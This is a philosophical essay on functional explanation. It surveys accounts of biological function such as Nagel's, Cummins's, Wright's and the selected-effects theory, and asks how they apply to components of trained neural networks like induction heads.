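# Functional explanation, future effects and circularity: saying what a component is for in biology and in trained neural networks

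## Explaining a part by what it is for

"Vertebrates have hearts because hearts pump blood" and "this network has an induction head because the head predicts repeated text" are both functional explanations, which explain something by citing what a part does. People have talked this way in biology since at least Aristotle. The second example concerns an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that an automatic procedure has adjusted. An induction head is a small part of such a network, and it helps the network continue a passage that has already appeared in the text.

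Either statement can answer two different questions. The first is why the part is there, such as why vertebrates have hearts or why this network contains a head of this sort. An answer that cites what the part does is a functional explanation of presence. The second is how the whole manages to do something, such as how blood gets round the body or how the network predicts the second half of a repeated sentence. Citing what the part does then gives a functional explanation of a capacity, which takes the part's existence for granted.

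Philosophers have disagreed about which question biologists are answering when they say what a part is for. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, the modern discussion usually starts from Ernest Nagel, who in 1961 took "the function of the heart is to pump blood" to explain why the heart is there. He reasoned that a vertebrate body with the usual organisation, in the usual surroundings, has a circulation, and that it would not have one without a heart, so it must have a heart. Robert Cummins held in 1975 that the statement instead explains what the heart contributes to circulation, much as a mechanic can explain how a car carries people by describing the pistons, without explaining why anyone fitted them.

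A person can know the answer to one question without knowing the answer to the other. In 1616, more than two centuries before Darwin explained how organs come to be as they are, William Harvey wrote that the heart's chief function is to pump blood through the arteries to the extremities. The encyclopedia entry *Teleological Notions in Biology* notes that Harvey never claimed to have found what circulation itself is for. Conversely, a dog breeder may know that a line has some trait because earlier breeders wanted its effect, but not know how the animal's body produces that effect.

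Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. The noise is as regular as the pumping, and doctors find it useful to listen to, but biologists don't say that hearts are for making it. Ruth Millikan pressed this example in 1989. Evidently, an effect can be useful without being a function. Noses hold up glasses, for example, but nobody thinks they are for that. Cummins held that whether an effect counts as a function depends on which capacity is being explained, not on the heart alone. Relative to the body's capacity to make sounds, the heart does function as a noise maker, and researchers' interests determine which capacity is worth explaining. Even on his view, someone has to pick a capacity first, and most of what a heart does will be irrelevant to it.

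A part can also have a function that it never performs. A worker bee's sting is for defence, though many workers die without having stung anything. Tugby's *Teleology* gives the example of a knife that is never used to cut. We therefore could not identify a part's function from a complete record of what it has done, because the record could include effects that are not functions, such as the heart's thump, and omit the function itself, as with a bee that never stung. For similar reasons, many philosophers want an account of function to allow for malfunction, so that a heart with a hole in its septum can count as malfunctioning, although Cummins rejects this requirement.

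### The parts of a trained network

Most of the networks discussed below are language models. A language model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its *weights* are the numbers, often billions, that determine how it turns input into output. The *loss* measures its error on the training data, and is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually came next.

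Training aims to lower the loss, usually by *gradient descent*. A computer works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, adjusts every weight a little in that direction, and repeats this many times. Developers often add *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the gradient counteracts the shrinkage. They also save copies of the network during training, called *checkpoints*, which researchers can use to look for when a part first appeared.

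Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The network holds a list of numbers, called activations, for each position in the text, and each layer adds to those numbers. An *attention head* is a part of a layer that moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each earlier position and copies information from the positions with high weight into the current one. Researchers say that the head "attends to" those positions.

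A *feature* is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to some concept, so that activations lie further along it when the concept is present in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also requires the direction to have a causal effect, meaning that pushing the activations along it, or suppressing it, should change how the model behaves with regard to that concept. Some researchers also use "feature" for the thing represented, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces a good deal of confusion to this double use. When we ask what a feature is for, we mean the direction, since the bridge is not part of the network. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together produce some behaviour, and "component" can mean anything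 from a single neuron up to a circuit.

Researchers mainly use two experiments to find out what a component does. *Ablation* disables the component, for instance by setting its output to zero, to see what changes. *Activation patching* replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates patching with a model completing "the capital of France is". The researcher replaces one component's activations with those the same model produced for "the capital of Italy is". If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that component matters to the difference between the two answers. The test cannot detect what the two prompts have in common, such as that the answer is a city.

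### The induction head

When a token A that was followed by B earlier in a text appears again, an induction head raises the probability that the network gives to B as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a text that runs "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where such a head favours "sat on the mat". The name comes from inductive reasoning: B followed A last time, so it will probably follow A this time.

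This takes two heads in different layers. In the sequence A B C A B, the right continuation is C. A previous-token head in the earlier layer copies into each position some information about the token just before it, so the position of C now carries information about the first B. At the second B, the induction head in the later layer attends to the position that carries information about an earlier B, which is the position of C, and copies C forward as a prediction. Without the first step, the induction head would have no way to match the second B to C, because those two positions start out with no information in common. This is why Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in models with two or more layers and none in ordinary models with one.

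*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses the term "induction head" for a mechanism that regular attention heads acquire in standard training. The rule works for any A and B, so it is not a stored table of word pairs. To find such heads, researchers therefore feed the model a string of random tokens twice, so that knowledge of English can't help, and check whether a head attends to the token that followed the current one on the first pass. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes a score of this kind, averaged over 1,000 random sequences, that gives each head a value between 0 and 1. Olsson and colleagues also require that the head's output make the attended token more likely.

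Ablation shows how much a model can depend on these heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave language models artificial sequences whose pattern the models had to pick up from the sequence itself, then set the output of every induction head to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance. A model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Disabling an equal number of other, randomly chosen heads made little or no difference, so the drop was not simply the result of disabling that many heads.

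The larger model's leftover ability fits a general pattern. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and that other parts often do some of the same work. They add that newer analyses treat induction as spread over many interacting features across layers, with individual heads taking part. The name "the induction head" is therefore slightly simplified but still workable.

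Like the heart's thump, some effects of an induction head are not what it is for. Olsson and colleagues compared their models' predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the part of training when induction heads form. The models got better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that recurs in the paragraph, but worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Induction heads seem likely to have caused both changes, given the kind of changes they were. If they did, wrongly expecting "Dursley" is as much an effect of the head as correctly completing the name, yet nobody would say the head is there to make that mistake. In a text that never repeats itself, the head has nothing useful to copy, so it resembles the unused sting.

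Olsson and colleagues use the word "function" when they call the induction head "a circuit whose function is to look back over the sequence" and predict the earlier completion. But their formal definition depends only on what a head does with repeated random tokens, so a head that passes the test is an induction head whatever the reason for its presence. The ablation results are likewise about how a model works. One could accept every finding in the last few paragraphs and still have no view on why the model contains such a head.

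### No blueprint to check

We can usually find out what part of an artefact is for by asking the people who designed or made it. Tugby mentions the bimetallic strip in a thermostat, whose function is to gauge temperature, and anyone who doubted this could consult the manufacturer's drawings. The parts of a trained network have no such drawings. Developers choose the general layout of layers and heads and the training procedure, but the procedure sets the weights, and what any given head does depends on the weights. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

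The result of training can surprise the people who ran it. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that other researchers had trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A person might do such sums by carrying, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. The researchers understood this only in retrospect.

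A researcher who wants to name a component's function therefore has to work backwards. Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps: divide the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The first step can be difficult because networks may lack obvious parts like the heart. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and Williams and colleagues observe that neurons and attention heads often do not match any one role. They also doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. The second step is risky because people who look at the inputs that most activate a component can come up with a plausible description even for a direction chosen arbitrarily. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has commonly presented hypotheses as conclusions.

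Nobody has a blueprint for an ordinary language model, but researchers sometimes compile a known program directly into a network's weights so that they can check their methods against a right answer. The program then serves as a blueprint, and a claim about what a component is for can be judged right or wrong.

Biologists have faced this problem for longer. Before Darwin, the best available explanation of why organisms suit their ways of life so well was that a benevolent Creator had designed them, so a claim about what an organ is for could be a claim about the Creator's plan. Most philosophers of biology since Darwin have looked for something else that would make such claims true, and their accounts are the obvious ones to try applying to neural networks.

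### Forward-looking explanations

If "because" in the two opening statements doesn't refer to a designer's intention, it seems to introduce an outcome. Tugby calls an explanation *forward-looking* when it explains "the presence, character, or activity of an item" by some possible future outcome that the item tends to bring about. Pumping blood explains the presence of hearts, and the function of cutting explains a knife's sharpness, which is part of its character. Tugby's example of activity is a donkey he saw in a picture, curling its upper lip as though it were laughing. He thought the pose was accidental until he learned that the movement exposes an organ with which donkeys sense pheromones in the air.

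An explanation can be forward-looking in this way without using the word "function". "Bees huddle together for the sake of keeping warm" is an example, and it doesn't imply that the bees have a purpose in mind. The definition requires a tendency towards a possible outcome, but the outcome doesn't have to occur, so the definition also covers the knife that never cuts.

An explanation of a network's capacity can cite what an induction head is doing now to account for what the network is doing now. But saying that the head is *there* because it predicts repeated text explains its presence by predictions it could make only once it was in place. The traditional objection is that the future would then have to act on the past.

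## Why reference to a future effect seems to explain nothing

*Functions* (Bigelow and Pargetter 1987) begins with three arguments that a part's later effects can't explain why the part exists. The paper doesn't separate them, but each has its own premises, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

The backward-causation argument is the traditional one:

1. To explain why a part exists, we have to cite something that helped to bring it about.
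2. Causes never come after their effects.
3. The effect that we call the part's function comes after the part.

Therefore, that effect does not explain why the part exists.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, agrees that not every explanation cites a cause, but thinks premise 1 still holds when we ask why a natural structure is there. We can calculate a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the building is that tall.

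The non-existence argument is about parts that never do what they are for:

1. Something that never happens cannot explain why a part exists.
2. Some parts never produce the effect that is their function. Most bees, for example, never sting anything.

Therefore, in those cases the effect does not explain why the part exists.

Strictly, this covers only unused stings. But a sting a bee later uses grew in the same way as one it never uses, so it would be odd if they needed different explanations. Bigelow and Pargetter also conclude more broadly that a function statement doesn't seem to describe any real, present property of the part.

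The redundancy argument asks what difference the effect makes:

1. The part would have existed, exactly as it is, even if the effect had not followed.
2. If a part would have been the same without something, citing that thing adds nothing to an explanation of the part.

Therefore, citing the effect adds nothing to an explanation of the part.

A child's new tooth is hard before the child chews anything, and it would be just as hard if the child ate only soup. Premise 2 is slightly too strong. If two people push a car that either could move alone, the car would have moved without the first person's push, yet that push is part of the explanation. But chewing isn't a second sufficient cause of the tooth's hardness, so this exception doesn't make chewing part of the explanation.

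### Which premises to give up

All three arguments concern what a particular part will do in the future, but most later accounts of function deny that function statements are about that. On the selected-effects account, a heart's function is what earlier hearts did that led natural selection to favour them. Those effects happened before this heart existed, and it might not have existed without them. On the dispositional account, a function is a tendency the part has now. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, and a bee's sting can likewise have its tendency even if the bee never uses it. Because a part has such a tendency only once it exists, the tendency could explain why the part persists or spreads, but not why it first appeared.

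Defenders of the organisational account point out that a heart lasts for years. According to *Teleological Notions in Biology*, they hold that the heart's pumping helps to maintain the body, which maintains the heart. Past beats can therefore help to explain why the heart is still there. Cummins, who holds the causal-role account, accepts that what a natural part does cannot explain why the part is there. He instead uses functions to explain the capacities of the whole.

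None of these accounts requires a cause to come after its effect. Poręba (2022), in *Teleology, backward causation, and the nature of concepts*, is unusual in taking that possibility seriously. He thinks a final cause, meaning the end for which something exists or happens, is the end itself, not somebody's earlier plan for it. He concludes that we must either take backward causation seriously or thoroughly rethink what concepts are.

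The idea of a final cause comes from Aristotle, who held that to understand a kidney we must know what it is for as well as what it is made of. Plato thought a divine craftsman had made living things after a pattern, whereas Aristotle thought the end was internal to the organism, so that an embryo develops towards its adult form because of a principle of change within it. He also thought that nothing else could replace the end in most biological explanations. Garson notes in *Function and Teleology* that the Greek word *aitia* can mean "reason" as well as "cause". If Aristotle meant "reason", he was saying what a good explanation has to contain, and he could reject premise 1 of the backward-causation argument without supposing that anything acts backwards in time. This position is coherent, and modern science doesn't refute it. But the redundancy argument still applies, because it is unclear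 what the end adds if the part would have been the same without it. Someone who treats final causes as irreducible can't answer this by analysing them into something else.

### Functional equivalents

Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, raised a separate objection in 1959. Even if a body needs a certain effect, that doesn't explain why this particular organ provides it, since something else could have done so. Hempel set out the general form of an argument from a need to the presence of a part, which Cummins quotes. For a person's left kidney, it would go like this:

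1. This person is in working order in ordinary surroundings.
2. A person in such surroundings is in working order only if wastes leave the blood.
3. If this person has a left kidney, wastes leave the blood.

Therefore, this person has a left kidney.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the right kidney alone or a dialysis machine might be removing the wastes. We could make the argument valid by changing premise 3 to "wastes leave the blood only if this person has a left kidney", but then the premise would be false.

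Nagel's argument from circulation to the heart has this second form. He knew of the objection, and replied that as far as anyone knows, green plants do need chlorophyll for photosynthesis. Cummins answers that this reply depends on the choice of example, since surgeons have kept vertebrates alive with artificial pumps. Nagel could have restricted his claim to normal circumstances, since a vertebrate that hasn't had surgery does need a heart. But even in normal circumstances, a person with two healthy kidneys doesn't need the left one. Cummins rejects the conclusion that the left kidney therefore has no function of its own, because that conclusion would imply that if scientists had at first known only about left kidneys, everything they said about the organ's function would have been false.

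We can still conclude that the person has some means of removing wastes. In Cummins's phrase, one can at best "deduce circulators from circulation", not hearts. This deduction doesn't help define "function", because "circulator" already describes a thing by its function. The deduction also doesn't explain why the circulator is there. If a plant is photosynthesising, we can infer that it contains chlorophyll, but only because chlorophyll explains photosynthesis. Photosynthesis is our evidence that the plant has chlorophyll, not the reason it has it.

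The same limit applies to neural networks. If a language model continues repeated text correctly, something in it must carry information forward from the earlier passage, but this needn't be an induction head. The 3-billion-weight model, for example, stayed above chance without its induction heads.

### Effects that interest us

Eliminativists accept that functions don't fit into a scientific picture of the world, and conclude that nature contains none. As Bigelow and Pargetter present the view, a function would have to be a present property that has effects and also involve a future event that might never occur, and no property could do both. Eliminativists expect talk of functions to fade from biology as talk of final causes faded from physics.

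Biologists still talk about functions, however, and some eliminativists explain this by saying that a "function" is just an effect that interests the speaker. The same kidney would then have different functions for an anatomist and a chef.

Mist makes rainbows, and people are interested in rainbows. If a function were just an effect that interests us, "the function of mist is to make rainbows" would be as acceptable as "the function of teeth is to pulp food". Bigelow and Pargetter presume that the claim about mist is plainly false, and that a physicist would say so. An eliminativist could reply that we merely have a habit of talking about animals, but not mist, as if somebody had designed them. This reply may be right, but it gives up the claim that our interests determine what counts as a function.

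Bigelow and Pargetter add that biologists assume that teeth would have had their function even if no humans had existed to take an interest in them, and that some functions interest nobody. They admit that this isn't conclusive. It relies on taking biologists at their word, which an eliminativist declines to do. But it does show that the eliminativist would have to revise much of biology, not just a few phrases.

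One could also limit which interests count. John Searle has argued that functions exist because we value life and survival, a view that Weber criticises in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*. Searle's version seems to exclude rainbows, which don't help anyone survive. But it would still make the function of teeth depend on us, so it doesn't answer the point about a world without human beings.

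Kant's position, as Garson describes it, is milder. It allows biologists to examine an organ *as if* somebody had made it for a purpose, because this helps them think of hypotheses, but the purpose is not part of the hypotheses. Poręba objects that not every purpose can be an "as if" purpose. If acting for a purpose only ever meant behaving as if one had a purpose, there would be nothing with a real purpose to compare that behaviour to. Deliberate human action is the obvious place to look for real purposes.

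### Plans that came first

On the prior-plan account, a thing has a function because somebody represented the effect beforehand and made the thing to get it. For example, the idea of breaking nuts open helped bring nutcrackers into existence. The account answers all three arguments, at least for nutcrackers. The plan came first, it existed whether or not anyone ever cracked a nut, and without it there would have been no nutcracker.

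Cummins accepts this kind of explanation for artefacts. The upright part of a sundial is there because somebody believed it would cast a useful shadow. That belief, not the shadow, helped cause the upright to be there. Cummins then imagines that the "sundial" is really a stone that fell from a ruined building and stuck in a mosaic, and that local people have told the time by it for centuries. Telling the time may now be its function, but that isn't why the stone is there.

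If functions require plans, then either somebody planned hearts or hearts have no function. Aquinas took the first option. He held that things without minds can pursue an end only if a mind directs them, as an archer directs an arrow, and used this to argue for the existence of God. Bigelow and Pargetter reply that functions are a matter for biology, not theology, even if God did foresee what hearts would do.

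The account has trouble with some artefacts too. Suppose a craftsman happens to make a hammer with a slightly different handle, and it drives nails better than the old ones. For generations, other craftsmen copy it as exactly as they can. The shape of the handle has the function of balancing the hammer, but none of them thought about balance. They knew only that hammers like this worked well. A defender of prior plans could say that they meant to copy whatever made the hammer work, which includes the balance. But they copied everything about the hammer, including any notch that made no difference, so their intention doesn't distinguish the handle's shape from such a notch. Likewise, the developers of a language model needn't have had an induction head in mind.

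Explaining functions by plans may also be circular. A plan represents a future state of affairs, and representations can be wrong. Many philosophers think function best explains this, so that a misrepresentation is something like a sign that fails to do what it is for. If they are right, an account that explains functions by representations already relies on functions, and it would fail even for nutcrackers. Garson adds that hearts have a function but don't represent anything, which is a reason to think function is the more basic notion.

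The biologist Ernst Mayr appealed not to minds but to "programs", such as the coded information in DNA, that lead a process towards a given end. But this account still mentions an end, and according to Garson, most accounts of biological information depend on the notion of function. Explaining function in terms of representation or information therefore risks circularity unless these can be explained without using function.

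### Systems that steer towards an end

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow (not the John Bigelow who wrote *Functions* with Pargetter) tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of *negative feedback*, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between its present state and some end state.

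Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed to call behaviour "teleological" when negative feedback controls it. A torpedo that homes in on its target qualifies, because signals from the target keep correcting its course. A clock doesn't qualify, although it has a designer and runs in an orderly way, because its movement isn't directed towards any final state. A gun doesn't qualify either, because somebody can just as well fire it at random.

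This idea can explain some behaviour in detail. A machine that overcorrects each time it misses will swing further and further to either side of the target. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in deliberate movement.

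Nagel and Christopher Boorse, another philosopher, defined the function of a part in a goal-directed system as its contribution to one of the system's goals. Blood, for example, stays at about 90 per cent water. The muscles release more water into it when the proportion falls too low, and the kidneys remove more when it rises too high. Keeping the proportion steady therefore counts as a goal, and removing excess water counts as a function of the kidneys. Boorse takes an organism's highest goals to be survival and reproduction. The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes a more recent version of the view that adds development and helping others.

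Feedback doesn't require the future to act on the past. The torpedo responds to signals it is receiving now, even if it later misses. It is harder to say which systems have goals. A ball released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, but few people would call that the ball's goal. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the variables controlling the system can be changed independently of one another. We also need to say what makes something a system's goal when the system never reaches it. Some philosophers answer that the system contains a representation of the goal, but then they face the worry about explaining representation by function.

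Even if these problems can be solved, the feedback in a torpedo explains why the torpedo turns towards a ship, but not why it contains a sensor. Similarly, the kidneys' response to excess water helps explain why blood stays at about 90 per cent water, but not why there are kidneys. Rosenblueth and colleagues didn't claim otherwise. They set final causes aside and described purpose, in their sense, as "quite independent of causality, initial or final."

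Hempel's objection is a particular problem for goal-directed systems. Philosophers often treat a system as goal-directed partly because it can reach the same end in several ways. For example, if the kidneys fail to remove enough water, sweating may remove some of it. But the more ways a body has of reaching a goal, the less the goal explains why it has any particular organ.

The account could explain why a part is still there if the goal included maintaining that part, and some defenders of the organisational account have built on this idea. The biologist Jacques Monod instead used feedback to explain how organisms behave in a goal-directed way, and natural selection to explain why they contain feedback systems at all.

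## Functions as effects for which a thing was selected

Monod used natural selection to explain why organisms have the parts they do. Many philosophers go a step further and define a part's function by what selection favoured, so that saying what a heart is for already tells us something about the history of hearts. They generally start from a formula that Larry Wright published in 1973. For Wright, to call Z the function of X is to make two claims:

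(a) the fact that X does Z explains why X is present, and

(b) Z results from the presence of X.

Clause (a) rules out the heart's noise as a function, since hearts are there because they pump, not because they make a noise. Clause (b) rules out cases like oxygen in the blood. Oxygen is there because it binds to haemoglobin, a protein in red blood cells, but we would not call binding its function. Binding is how the oxygen comes to be in the blood, not a consequence of its being there.

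Clause (a) is compatible with the three arguments against future effects if we take "X" to stand for a kind of thing. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, uses the example of zebra stripes, which seem to deter biting flies because tsetse flies avoid landing on striped surfaces. In the past, stripes kept flies off, so striped zebras left more offspring than plain ones, which is part of why zebras have stripes today. When we say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter flies, we are explaining the presence of today's stripes by the effects of earlier ones. This explanation applies to a newborn zebra's stripes whether or not the zebra ever meets a fly.

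### Pebbles and hoses

Wright's formula counts too many effects as functions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functional explanation* gives the well-known example of a pebble that props up a rock in a stream. Without the rock, the current would wash the pebble away. The pebble is therefore there because it props up the rock, and it props up the rock as a result of being there. By Wright's formula, propping up the rock is the pebble's function, which seems absurd.

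Christopher Boorse gave a harder case in *Wright on functions* (1976). A scientist has built a laser, which a rubber hose supplies with chlorine gas. The hose springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks the scientist out before he can mend it, so the leak stays. The leak is there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a consequence of the leak, but releasing gas is not what the leak is for.

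Ruth Millikan in 1984 and Karen Neander in 1991 dealt with such cases by requiring a history of selection, in which things that had the effect did better than those that lacked it. The pebble wasn't selected over others that propped up rocks less well, and there was no population of hoses in which leaky ones outlasted sound ones.

The pebble owes its place to its effect, but González de Prado and Saborido (2023) argue in *Biological Purposes Beyond Natural Selection* that existing because of an effect is different from existing *in order to* produce it. Rivals matter because selection keeps some items and rejects others, which gives us a standard by which an item can succeed or fail. A gardener who cuts down weeds and spares flowers effectively treats the flowers as satisfactory. We can describe this sorting without mentioning success, so the standard comes from the process and we don't have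 to assume it at the start. They acknowledge that some philosophers will deny that a purely causal process could produce any standard.

Requiring selection also stops an effect from counting as a function if it helped only once, by luck. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, imagines a pig whose ears look so eerie in the moonlight that they frighten off a wolf. The pig survives to breed, so its descendants' ears exist partly because its own ears scared the wolf. But pigs with frightening ears did not tend to leave more offspring, so scaring wolves is not what pigs' ears are for.

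Allen and Bekoff, in *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, give a compact version of the resulting definition. A function of a trait is an effect that helped, in ancestral populations, to preserve the trait in descendant populations, through the differential survival and reproduction of those that had it. This is the selected-effects account, which philosophers also call etiological because it defines functions by their causal history. (Some critics charge that it makes functional explanations of presence empty, which is a separate matter from the cases here.)

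Hearts that pumped well also thumped, so the noise became as common as the pumping. But an animal would have done equally well with a silent heart, and would have died if its heart moved no blood, however much noise it made. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and the noise is a by-product.

The definition also separates functions from benefits. McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, applies it to two cases that Cummins had raised against the idea that a function is whatever contributes to life and health. In certain salmon, the reproductive system kills the fish when it works properly. Its function is still reproduction, because earlier salmon left descendants by means of it. Adrenaline helps overweight people lose harmful fat, but this is probably not one of its functions, since obesity is unlikely to have killed many of our ancestors.

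### Failing to do what a thing is for

Wright's formula is also too narrow. If we apply clause (b) to a particular heart, that heart has the function of pumping blood only if it does pump blood. But a heart in fibrillation only quivers, and the eyes of someone blind from birth have never seen anything, and we still want to say what they are for.

On the selected-effects account, a heart's function depends on what hearts did in the organism's ancestors, but its ability to perform that function depends on its present condition. A thing can therefore have a function it can't perform. Garson compares having a function to being an igneous rock or somebody's sibling, which also depends on history.

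This explains malfunction, which occurs when a part has a function but is unable to perform it. The quivering heart is malfunctioning, but the unused sting isn't, because it could do its job if the occasion arose. The same is true of the many sperm that never reach an egg. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* describes one way a part can come to malfunction. The mechanism that produces it may be working in abnormal conditions, so that the part lacks the structure it needs to do its job.

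Philosophers often say that functions are "normative" because they set a standard that a thing can fail to meet. This standard has nothing to do with ethics. González de Prado and Saborido point out that a murder can be successful *as a murder* without being good in any other way.

Garson thinks that much of medicine would be incoherent without the concept of malfunction. If we looked only at what a kneecap's structure allows it to do, a crushed kneecap would just be a kneecap that can do different things. His claim may be too strong, because doctors could still treat whatever their patients wanted to be rid of. But if a disease involves a malfunction, and functions depend on history, a condition can't become a disease just because society dislikes it.

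### Traits without a history

Suppose a mutation gives one moth a new pattern that improves its camouflage. The pattern is useful straight away, but no earlier moth had it, so on the selected-effects account it doesn't yet have a function. Dong and Piccinini (2024), in *Rethinking Functions*, prefer a version of Boorse's goal-based account. They regard useful new mutations as "clearly functional", a claim that *Selection is Inescapable (Part 1)* quotes and disputes. Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi, in *Selection is Inescapable (Part 2)*, reply that the goal-based account has several problems because it ignores selection, and propose a compromise that still requires past selection.

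A more extreme case is Swampman, from Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment, in which a freak accident in a swamp produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of Davidson. Swampman's heart beats like anyone else's. But Swampman has no ancestors, so the selected-effects account implies that his heart has no function and wouldn't be malfunctioning if it stopped beating.

Most people find this hard to believe. Millikan responds that she is offering a theoretical definition of "function", not describing what people ordinarily mean by the word. The definition "water is H₂O" might likewise turn out to exclude something that looks just like water. Neander, who was analysing the concept modern biologists use, argued that the result is less strange than it seems.

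Describing Swampman's heart explains how blood gets round his body, just as it does for Davidson. But the heart is there because of an accident in a swamp, and pumping played no part in that. Likewise, the fact that the pattern hides moths doesn't explain why the first camouflaged moth has it. So the selected-effects account gets both cases right as an account of functional explanations of why something is present. The cases are a serious problem only if the account is meant to cover every use of the word "function".

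### Lost functions

Ostriches have wings partly because selection favoured flight in their remote ancestors, but the wings are no longer for flying. If every effect that selection ever favoured were still a function, ostrich wings would be malfunctioning because they don't enable ostriches to fly.

In 1994, Peter Godfrey-Smith amended the account so that a trait's functions are the effects that explain why selection has maintained it recently. Flight is then still a function of pigeons' wings, but not of ostriches'. The amendment also allows functions to change. McClamrock suggests that the earliest wings probably spread because they helped to regulate temperature, and that selection for flight took over only later.

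In 1993, Paul Griffiths proposed a measure of what counts as recent selection. It is the time a useless version of the trait would take to shrink noticeably, given the mutation rate and the population size. If the trait has gone that long without helping its bearers in the old way, it is a vestige with respect to that function. Capraru objects that a trait with a very low mutation rate would then keep its function for a very long time, and he sees no reason why the mutation rate should matter. Griffiths could reply that it matters because selection can maintain a trait only if inferior variants turn up for it to remove.

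Philip Kitcher's moth example is harder to accommodate. Selection gave these moths a camouflage pattern long ago. Recently a few moths with better patterns appeared but happened to die from an unrelated cause, such as insecticide. The old pattern has survived by luck rather than recent selection, yet it still seems to be for camouflage. Godfrey-Smith accepts that if many traits persist through mere inertia, many of our function statements are false, and says "there is no avoiding risks of this sort" if functions are to explain why traits are there.

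Capraru would rather drop the requirement of selection and put something else in its place. On his definition, a thing has the function of causing some effect when two conditions hold:

1. The causal explanation of its origin makes it normal for the thing to cause that effect.
2. It is also normal for the thing to contribute, by causing the effect, to the "homestates" of whatever produced it.

A homestate is a state that a system tends to reach by adjusting to disturbances, as a homing torpedo does. Survival and reproduction are homestates of a pig, and the pig's body produces its ears. The second condition rules out cases like the stream, as selection did before, because a stream doesn't adjust itself to keep pebbles in place.

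"Normal" here means roughly "average". To find what is normal for a pig's ears, we would list all the ways its ancestors' ears had helped them, giving the most weight to the most recent ancestors. Hearing would count as a function. So would camouflage for Kitcher's moths, because their recent ancestors hid successfully, whether or not any rivals lost out. The ancestors of ostriches flew too long ago for flight to count for much.

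Capraru admits that whether ancient flights help explain an ostrich's wings depends on what we want to know, because a biologist studying the remote origin of wings would certainly mention them. He therefore has to rely on the weighting to settle the matter, but he doesn't say how quickly the weights should fall. His proposal is about as vague on this point as Godfrey-Smith's "recent". That vagueness may be acceptable, because wings presumably stopped being for flight gradually.

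### Why this animal has a heart

All of this assumes that past selection can explain why a part is there, which Cummins denies. Some single-celled organisms have contractile vacuoles, small sacs that expel excess water. According to Cummins, such an organism has a vacuole because its genes specify one, and would have one whether or not vacuoles were useful. Natural selection can remove some genetic plans and leave others, which explains why organisms with vacuoles are around. But it doesn't produce the plans, so it doesn't explain why those organisms have vacuoles.

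Elliott Sober has made a similar argument. Suppose a choir admits only people who can read music. The audition explains why everyone in the choir can read music, but not why Anna, one of its members, can. She can because she had lessons as a child. Sober thinks selection likewise explains how common a trait is in a population, not why any particular individual has it.

McClamrock agrees that this vacuole's own work played no part in producing it, and that usefulness doesn't determine which mutations occur. But usefulness does affect which genetic plans get passed on. Earlier vacuoles kept their bearers alive to reproduce, and this organism inherited its plan from those bearers. He concludes that the work of earlier vacuoles is among the causes of this one. In his view, Cummins is right that a part's effects can't cause that very part, but wrong to infer that a function can't help to cause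 the presence of parts of its kind.

I think the two sides are partly answering different questions.

If earlier vacuoles had been useless, this organism would probably never have existed, so McClamrock is right that their usefulness helps to explain why this vacuole exists. But a history of useless vacuoles wouldn't have produced this same organism without a vacuole, so Cummins and Sober are right that its genes and development explain why it has a vacuole *rather than lacking one*.

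Selection can eliminate existing traits, but Neander and Godfrey-Smith point out that it can also make new ones more likely to appear. When selection spreads an early version of a trait, there are more individuals in which the next improvement could occur. Garson accepts this, but thinks selection still explains only why the population contains the trait, not why one particular zebra, whom he calls Amadi, has stripes. He doesn't regard this as a problem for the selected-effects account, because a biologist who says what stripes are for is normally explaining why zebras in general have them.

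A trait can have a function even if it is rare. About 1 per cent of male ruffs, a species of wading bird, look like females, and selection may keep the proportion that low. Their unusual features still have functions, which help to explain why the population contains any such males. On Garson's view, though, a statement about a single thing, such as "this network has an induction head because the head predicts repeated text", would need support other than a history of selection in a population.

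### Selection without copying

Millikan and Neander restrict selection to things that reproduce or are copied. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, thinks this restriction is arbitrary. His main example is the synapse, the connection through which one neuron affects another cell. Synapses don't have offspring, but some outlast others because of what they do.

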